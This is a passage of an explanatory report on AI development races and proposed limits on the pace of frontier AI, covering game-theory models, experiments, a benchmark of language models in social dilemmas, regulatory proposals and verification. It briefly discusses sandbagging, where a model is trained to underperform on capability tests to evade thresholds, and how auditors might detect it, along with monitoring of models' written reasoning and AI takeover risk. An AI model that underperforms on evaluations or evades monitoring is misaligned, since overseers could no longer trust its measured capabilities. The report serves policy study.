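The value of cheating is 0.345 if the lag is zero, the same as open racing, and it rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when the lag L is about 0.61, so pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than that. With a lag of 0.61, a cheating developer would gain a permanent lead of about 0.30 units of capability, which would make its profits roughly 36% higher than if its rival were level.

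The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None: pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Any lag |

With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag above 0.61, each developer gains by racing secretly while the other paces, although both prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. Hidden progress has turned a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking internal research. A shorter lag could turn the game back into a problem of trust, but only at an intermediate hazard. Developers race at a low hazard even when they can see each other's work, and at a high hazard they can pace without seeing it.

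Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of hazard here, so even a very short lag does not guarantee pacing. This does not contradict the earlier result for hazards above 1, which uses a stricter test that requires a strategy to be the best reply in every situation, including when one developer is ahead and could make the frontier safe by slowing down. Two developers that are level and both expect a race never reach that situation.

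The figure of 0.61 has no fixed equivalent in months. If the example's discount rate of 3 per unit of time stood for 10% a year, one unit would last 30 years and the permitted lag would be about 18 years. The figure is therefore no basis for deciding how often to inspect a data centre. The comparison between the length of the lag and the size of the lead a developer could build during it still applies outside the example.

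### When a rival might never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, which appeared two months earlier, each developer advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can never resume. Only advancing creates danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped, but both continue to profit from what they have built.

If each developer can immediately see when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will race. Neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if it knew that its rival would go no further, because either can stop there and be confident that the other will immediately follow. Developers also never stop before the point they would choose if their rival had not started. With parameters from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, these limits are about 3.5 and 1.9 units of technology.

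If news of a stop arrives late, the developer that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, racing forever is an equilibrium. Faster news usually helps, as in the pacing model, but it can do harm if developers doubt each other.

Suppose each thinks that its rival may be a type that will never stop, whatever happens. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer might put the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%. The effect of faster news is then uneven:

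- With an average delay of 3 units of time, rational developers can both stop at once. Racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- With a delay of 1, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With a delay of 0.5, stopping is possible again.

When news of a rival's actions arrives faster, a developer loses less by racing until the rival has visibly stopped. If both developers wait for that, neither stops. Stopping first is in a developer's interest only when news arrives faster still, because a rational rival will then stop in response before much damage is done.

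The problem is worst when trust is this low. If the delay is 0.5 and each developer thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational, two rational developers have less than a 1% chance of racing forever. Distrust should also do less harm to pacing than to a permanent stop, since a developer that slows down first can speed up again. But neither paper models distrust and reversible restraint together.

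*Racing to Ruin* also shows why more danger does not always produce more restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone stops developing it. A severe but constant hazard gives developers no reason to stop, because stopping does not reduce it. It also makes them more reckless, because they have less future profit to protect. In the pacing model, high danger encourages restraint because developers can escape it by slowing down while safety research catches up. That argument depends on safety research making powerful systems safe.

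### Unknown safety progress

Developers in the pacing model know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it is rising, and they cannot affect that rate. They count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about losses to everyone else.

In the worked example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium if safety progress (g) is 0.5 but not if it is below 0.1. Developers that disagree about how quickly safety research is advancing could therefore disagree about whether their agreement is worth keeping.

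In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this uncertainty for a single developer. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are the group's judgments, not measurements.

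A regulator in Gan's model makes two promises before it knows how productive safety research is. It promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of about 1% and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Without better protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, reducing it to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety research. If safety research turns out to be little more than half as productive as assumed, the regulator has to break one of its promises.

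Developers must also take the extra computing power for safety from some other use. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share and the frontier advances more slowly.

### A prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same scenario to three rival developers in one country. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe destroys every developer's prospects. Otherwise, a developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value.

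| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule, which would maximise the developers' joint payoff, allows only 0.06% of computing power to go to capability research, so it looks more like a long pause than a moderate slowdown. If fear of a foreign rival limits the delay to a year, the chance of catastrophe remains close to one half.

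Racing is so much faster because a developer that waits alone loses more and removes less of the hazard. Under the common rule, the developers lose 0.25% to discounting for each month's delay, and the delay does not affect who wins the prize. A developer that delays alone also loses ground to its rivals, which raises its loss to 2.75%. But it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by waiting together. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would bring a benefit of at least 8.25%, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

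Gan estimates that removing the prize for speed closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each developer first counts the full hazard its own research adds, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The prize and the failure to count that hazard make each other worse, so neither figure alone is the right one. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the assumed racing speed, so the results cannot show that real developers are racing for a prize.

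Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. In the pacing model, such a pledge can hold when the hazard is moderate and progress is visible. The results differ mainly because Gan's developers each choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that cheats. Real developers can change course, though perhaps not quickly once they have spent billions of dollars on data centres. Gan's result is therefore a better guide to a pledge that nobody checks than to one where rivals can detect cheating and respond.

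Faster safety progress encourages pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's model racing developers respond to it by speeding up. If a rule makes each of them use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4.1%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

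Gan's developers would reach the coordinated pace without a speed limit if all of them immediately published every capability finding. Nobody could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. This goes much further than making progress visible, because rivals could also use the findings. Real developers would publish late or keep some research private, and either would restore part of the reason to race. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Gan leaves those rivals out of this model, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers them.

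More domestic rivals also make the race shorter and riskier. Two racing developers take 27.7 months and run a 53% risk of catastrophe, compared with 18 months and 75% for three, and 14.6 months and 81% for four. These figures assume that adding a developer does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. The risk rises because each developer has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller share of the hazard its own research adds.

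## What changes with many developers, and how do people and AI models play such games?

Adding developers makes restraint harder to sustain, because a single developer that keeps racing can take the prize while the others hold back. Most research on larger groups uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever earns more instead of working out their best strategy. People and AI models playing such games often hold back where simple theory predicts racing, but they also race in some games where both sides could safely hold back.

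### Developers that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to dominate some field of AI. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves one step per round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves s steps. The first to finish gets a large prize, and developers that tie share it. The developers also divide a smaller income in each round. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

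The model has 100 developers, each using one of three strategies. Some are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and it is more likely to switch to the other's strategy the more the other earns.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers each expect half of it. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when p exceeds 1 − 1/s.

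For safety to spread, it must also do well against unsafe rivals. Suppose a developer meets one safe rival and one unsafe rival. If it is safe, it gets half a prize from the first and nothing from the second. If it is unsafe, it gets a whole prize from the first and half a prize from the second, both multiplied by s(1 − p). Safety spreads only if 0.5 is greater than 1.5s(1 − p), which means p must exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

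If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Needless |

"Harmful" here means lowering developers' average payoff, which is how Han and colleagues measure welfare, so harm to the public does not count. That may be reasonable when a product fails and ruins its maker, but few people would accept a 30% chance of a catastrophe because it made AI companies richer on average. Copying also requires that some developers survive, so they can learn from a rival's bankruptcy but not from a disaster that ends the race for everyone.

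In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. With one set of payoffs and no monitoring, developers would earn more by being unsafe whenever p is below 50%, yet conditional safety spreads once p is above 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when p is between 25% and 50%. But in a version of their model where a disaster hits both developers equally, both thresholds are 50%, so there is no longer a case for encouraging risk.

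### One developer outside the agreement

With N developers in a short race, safety is still better for the group when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but cheating becomes more tempting. A lone cheat takes the whole prize instead of sharing it N ways, so cheating pays off unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(sN). For safety to spread, p must exceed 1 − 1/(sNH), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The table again assumes that unsafe developers are 50% faster.

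| Developers | Safety is better for the group above | A lone cheat loses out above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race after a breach can hold two developers to a safe pace. Retaliation doesn't work in Han and colleagues' model because the unsafe developer gains a lead in the first round and never loses it. In the version with many developers, conditionally safe developers also turn unsafe if anyone in the group was unsafe in the previous round.

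All the developers in this model start at the same level, which makes an outsider more dangerous than one that starts far behind. If members of an agreement advance one step per round and an outsider advances 1.5, the members' ten-step lead would last 20 rounds. An agreement needs to include every developer that could overtake its members before the agreement ends, which may be far fewer than all the developers in the world.

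The model includes little about how the number of developers affects detection. Inspectors have a fixed chance of catching unsafe behaviour, and in the version with many developers they catch either every unsafe developer or none. But it should be harder to tell who cheated in a larger group. If two developers have an agreement and one learns of a forbidden training run that wasn't its own, it knows the other is responsible. With ten developers, it may know only that somebody cheated, and if it races in response, it punishes eight innocent developers along with the culprit.

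False alarms also become more likely as more developers join. If each developer has a 2% chance per year of attracting a false accusation, an agreement between two has about a 4% chance per year of at least one. With ten developers, the chance is about 18%. If inspectors could identify which developer broke the agreement, the other members would be able to penalise that developer and keep to the agreed pace themselves.

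Catching a cheat is not enough if the penalty is small. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer caught by inspectors loses only that round's income. In a short race, that loss is small compared with the prize, so better monitoring barely changes the outcome.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

A stronger penalty would slow down a developer that cheats. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such a penalty to a two-player version of the race. Before starting, developers can commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. In one case, the penalty slows a developer that breaks the commitment from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, and slows the rival that punishes it by 0.3. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty.

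Han and colleagues compare this with punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise. If punishment is cheap and severe, punishing everyone suppresses risk-taking even where the developers would be better off with it. If punishment is less efficient, unsafe behaviour remains common where safety would be better for the group. Voluntary commitments reduce both problems:

- At a low risk of disaster, most developers refuse to commit and are openly unsafe.
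- At a moderate risk, most commit, keep their word and punish those that don't.
- At a high risk, most are safe without any commitment.

Commitments work at moderate risk because developers who make them hold back only with partners who have also committed, so a developer that refuses gets no benefit from their caution. Results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty.

However, if punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers make the commitment and break it. The model also allows for developers that keep their promises but leave punishment to others. The temptation to do this should grow with the number of members, since each can hope that another will do the punishing.

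Han and colleagues expect similar results in larger groups. In the two-player model, however, a developer can proceed safely with a partner that has committed and race against one that has not. A frontier developer can't adjust to each rival this way, because it faces them all at once and has only one pace. If a single capable rival refuses to join an agreement, the members must either race as well or let it gain on them. The freedom to stay out, which protects useful risk-taking in the two-player model, could therefore undo an agreement among many developers.

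### A race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. Safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

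The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2. But a winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower for winners who had played unsafe less often.

After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but did not find one. They separately measured participants' willingness to gamble, and it did not predict unsafe choices.

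Raising the risk may have had so little effect because the rules greatly rewarded a single unsafe choice, even at the highest risk level. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safely can each expect to earn 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright, and its expected earnings rise to about 109 units at the lowest risk level and 99 at the highest.

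Participants seemed to respond more to each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. Being behind was associated with unsafe choices mainly when both players had just made safe ones, and only some of the regressions found a clear effect.

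Matching a rival's last move is roughly what an assurance game requires. But in most two-player models of the AI race, restraint also depends on how bad a disaster would be. In this experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, which is a reason to doubt that greater danger will automatically lead to more caution. However, the disaster hurt only the player who caused it, and participants could not talk to each other or make an agreement. They were also strangers playing for £2, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company's board would act with billions of dollars at stake.

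### Governments and companies around a table

Tabletop exercises give players many more options. In Intelligence Rising, teams play two governments and two technology companies that are trying to build advanced AI. Each turn, they divide their research effort and choose two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. They can keep their choices secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

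*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, but five games at conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Teams frequently stole AI models or research secrets from one another.

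In the two-player models, a side that loses the race only gets a lower payoff, but in these games the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman warned of this danger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that good outcomes often depend on rival states agreeing to respect each other's autonomy. An agreement that covered only the speed of development would still leave states afraid of losing that autonomy.

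The evidence is the reflections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Their views could influence what happened, since they decided whether players' actions succeeded. Many players also came from groups already interested in AI risk. The exercise is useful for finding moves that simple models leave out, but it cannot show how likely real governments are to make them.

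### How AI models choose

AI models may advise the people who make these decisions, or eventually make some of them. *GT-HarmBench* tests 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on known AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model chooses once for each side, without knowing the other side's choice. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that was best for the two sides together.

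| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash played roughly as theory predicts for self-interested players, cooperating far more in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game.

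When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and gave only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice 91% of the time on average. Cooperation in the original scenarios therefore depended partly on how the stories described the stakes.

The researchers also tested ways to improve cooperation with six of the models. Telling them that a trusted mediator had recommended an action raised the share of choices that were best for both sides from 62% to about 93%, though some of that gain may reflect the models' training to follow instructions. Binding contracts added only about three percentage points overall and made outcomes worse in games of chicken. When models learned that the other side would give way, they often pressed ahead, and the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38%. Non-binding messages raised that share to 26%.

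These are single choices by models that mostly date from late 2025, so they cannot show how a newer system would behave over years of negotiation. They are also poor evidence about human leaders, except when those leaders rely on AI for advice. Rivals who consulted different models could then get opposite recommendations. In the autonomous weapons scenario, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

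## What would a speed limit restrict?

A speed limit on AI must restrict something a regulator can define. It could limit the computing power used in training, the share of computing power spent on capability research, the measured capability of models, their release, or their use in building successors. Each limit would slow only one part of development, and a developer under pressure from rivals would shift its effort to the unrestricted parts.

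### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cap on it would stop developers from running ever larger training runs, but they could still build more capable systems from runs of the same size. In an older talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, the speaker guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, counting as software everything except computing power, such as better algorithms, data and prompting. If that is right, freezing training compute would at first cut the pace of progress by about half, and AI systems that do research could then speed up the remaining software progress.

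A regulator could instead restrict how developers divide their computing power. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan borrowed, suggests that developers use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. They would keep earning money from existing models while new ones arrived more slowly.

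Developers could get around these shares by buying training data that customers had generated with the developers' own models, so the AI Futures Project would forbid them to buy such data or to train on customers' activity. Safety research can also make models more capable. The group assumes that this spillover would equal another 5% of computing power, which doubles the effective share for capability research. It would therefore make developers publish most of the code and results from their safety work, since they gain little from discoveries they must share with rivals.

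A fixed share does not limit the total amount of capability research, however. A developer that cut such research from 50% of its computing power to 5% would be doing as much as before once it had ten times as many chips. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a constant share adds most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. Extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

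### Capability and release

A limit on capability is closer to the definition of pacing. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an early form of this limit. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and only developers whose safeguards are not ready must delay their work. For example, a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would need strong protection against misuse.

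Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. A regulator enforcing a capability limit could then forbid them to use a dangerous model, but not prevent its creation. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests, known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and using AI systems to search the developer's research records. It would be harder to catch a developer that kept a model just below the threshold on tested skills and improved it on everything else.

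Release is the easiest step for outsiders to see. Limiting it would protect the public from misuse and delay the developer's income, but the developer could still use the model to build the next one. Musk acknowledged this in response to Amodei's September essay. He said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

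In *should we pace ai self improvement*, Fist and Khan warn that withholding models from release for longer could give one company great power over everyone else, for example in cyber operations or persuasion. They note that companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. A longer delay could also undermine an agreement, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag between development and deployment makes secret racing more profitable.

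The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a developer's work over a given period leads to a catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling, perhaps 1% a month. A developer could then move faster by choosing a safer design, even an inefficient one. In the group's illustration, this reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. But the assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

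### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei combined several kinds of limit in an outline for federal law. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
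2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** These become compulsory at every frontier company.
4. **A waiting period.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
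5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them. It blocks the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without meeting the standards.

The waiting period and the thresholds would set the pace, while the other principles would mainly give regulators information about what developers were doing. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on computing power. Thresholds would also cover a model that became dangerous through better algorithms. He proposed no values for them, so it is impossible to say how much his law would slow developers down.

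He wants the law to bind every frontier company because one that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* made an earlier, voluntary proposal. Each developer would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The difficulty is that one such competitor could release all the others from their promises.

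The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn was much weaker than the essay. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Under Amodei's pacing principle, the government could act before any danger was imminent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language.

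### How much would a waiting period slow progress?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor and give people time to study the new model first.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to produce each generation of models. If all progress stopped during a 90-day wait, a generation would take 210 days, and the pace would fall by 90/210, or about 43%. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying on itself, would cut the pace by 14/134, or about 10%.

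But progress wouldn't stop, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 25% faster than the old one, researchers get as much done in 90 days with the old model as in 72 days with the new one. The wait then sets them back only 18 days, and the pace falls by 18/138, or about 13%.

| Wait | All progress stops | New model would double research speed | New model would add 25% |
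|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 13% |

The true effect could be smaller still, because a developer could use the wait for tasks that don't need the newest model, such as preparing data or installing chips. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's own training delay and made up for part of it.

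A fixed wait would slow development far more if recursive self-improvement greatly accelerated research. A model that did research ten times as fast as its predecessor might be able to produce the next generation in 12 days. During a 90-day wait, the older model would do as much of that work as the new one could do in nine days. The new model would then need three more days, so the generation would take 93 days instead of 12, and the pace would fall by 87%. People who doubt that such an acceleration will happen should therefore expect the rule to cause little delay.

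The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for a much stricter version, in which developers could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a developer finished a new model every 120 days, its researchers would be using one that was two or three generations old. The public would usually get a new model before the developer could use it for research, the reverse of the normal order.

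Developers could evade either rule by disguising what a model was doing. A critic of Anthropic's 14-day trial objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. Under Amodei's version, a developer might also evade the rule by releasing a series of small upgrades, none "much more capable" than the last. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse, though safety researchers would then also lose access to the best models. Fist and Khan would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage developers to move people and computing power into safety research, defences and practical uses of AI.

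### Limits relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

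Amodei's thresholds depend on safeguards, so a developer whose safety work was good enough could always continue. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, a concern that alignment research might not resolve. They left it to society to decide how large a gap between AI and human understanding is acceptable.

Altman and Brockman's plan relies on shared industry standards and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that broke it. They did suggest that the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

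To measure capability, they favour perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave log-perplexity scores for several of the company's models. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token about a 37% chance.

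| Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none will pass until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects more efficient algorithms. A limit based on it would therefore still apply if AI systems began to discover better training methods in quick succession, which Pachocki thinks could happen as soon as 2027.

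However, perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. A developer could comply with a similar limit today by holding back on pretraining and working harder on reasoning.

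Comparing developers is also difficult, because the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens. OpenAI's figures come from its private codebase, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The score also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence, so improvements of the same size would not always add the same amount of danger.

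Perplexity is an even weaker guide to how intelligent a model is compared with people. Neither OpenAI post gives a human score, and a person's skill at guessing the next token in computer code would be little evidence of their ability to oversee an AI system. The company would have to use its other tests to compare a model's intelligence with people's.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks and other critics see such proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In August 2026 Sacks described a proposed industry body that would test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he expected long delays, a victory for China and "pure regulatory capture".

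The economic argument concerns fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits while a startup cannot. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it and a startup with $50 million pays 40%. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites a similar point Mark Zuckerberg made about social media rules in 2018, when he said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply but a smaller one might struggle.

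Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer only if its models were very large and it also met one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The startup in the example would therefore face no costs under it.

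A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what current frontier models use. The objection to the definition is fair, but small companies would still be exempt if the final law kept the framework's financial tests. The rules would be hardest on a well-funded newcomer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research but has little revenue, because it would have to meet the same safety standards as Anthropic or OpenAI with a much smaller staff.

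A waiting period would affect competition differently from an audit, because the company with the most capable model gives up the most by not using it, and followers can catch up while it waits. If Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as Sacks says, a speed limit on new frontier models would hurt them more than it would hurt their challengers.

In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks also argues that developers don't need a regulator because they have good reasons to be careful. He says customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, and a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims. Amodei wants to keep that liability in full, even for companies that comply with the new rules, but he does not think it is enough by itself. A lawsuit can compensate victims only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost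 far more than any developer could pay.

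## Can compliance with a slower pace be checked?

Verification means checking that parties are keeping to an agreement, and what they need to check depends on the kind of limit they choose. Inspectors can probably find a large data centre, and they may one day be able to confirm what its chips have computed. Limits on research would be much harder to check, because many useful experiments need only a few chips and forbidden work can look much like permitted work.

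| Limit on | What an inspector would need to observe |
|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Every large cluster of chips, and what each has been training |
| Share of computing power for capability research | The purpose of each job that the chips run |
| Capability | Every internal model, including those the developer never releases |
| Use of new models in research | Which model helped with which piece of work |
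| Research into better algorithms | Small experiments, code and unpublished ideas |

Rivals can photograph data centres from space and count chips. Training runs, models and research are harder to check because they are information, which a developer can copy, relabel or delete.

### Finding the chips

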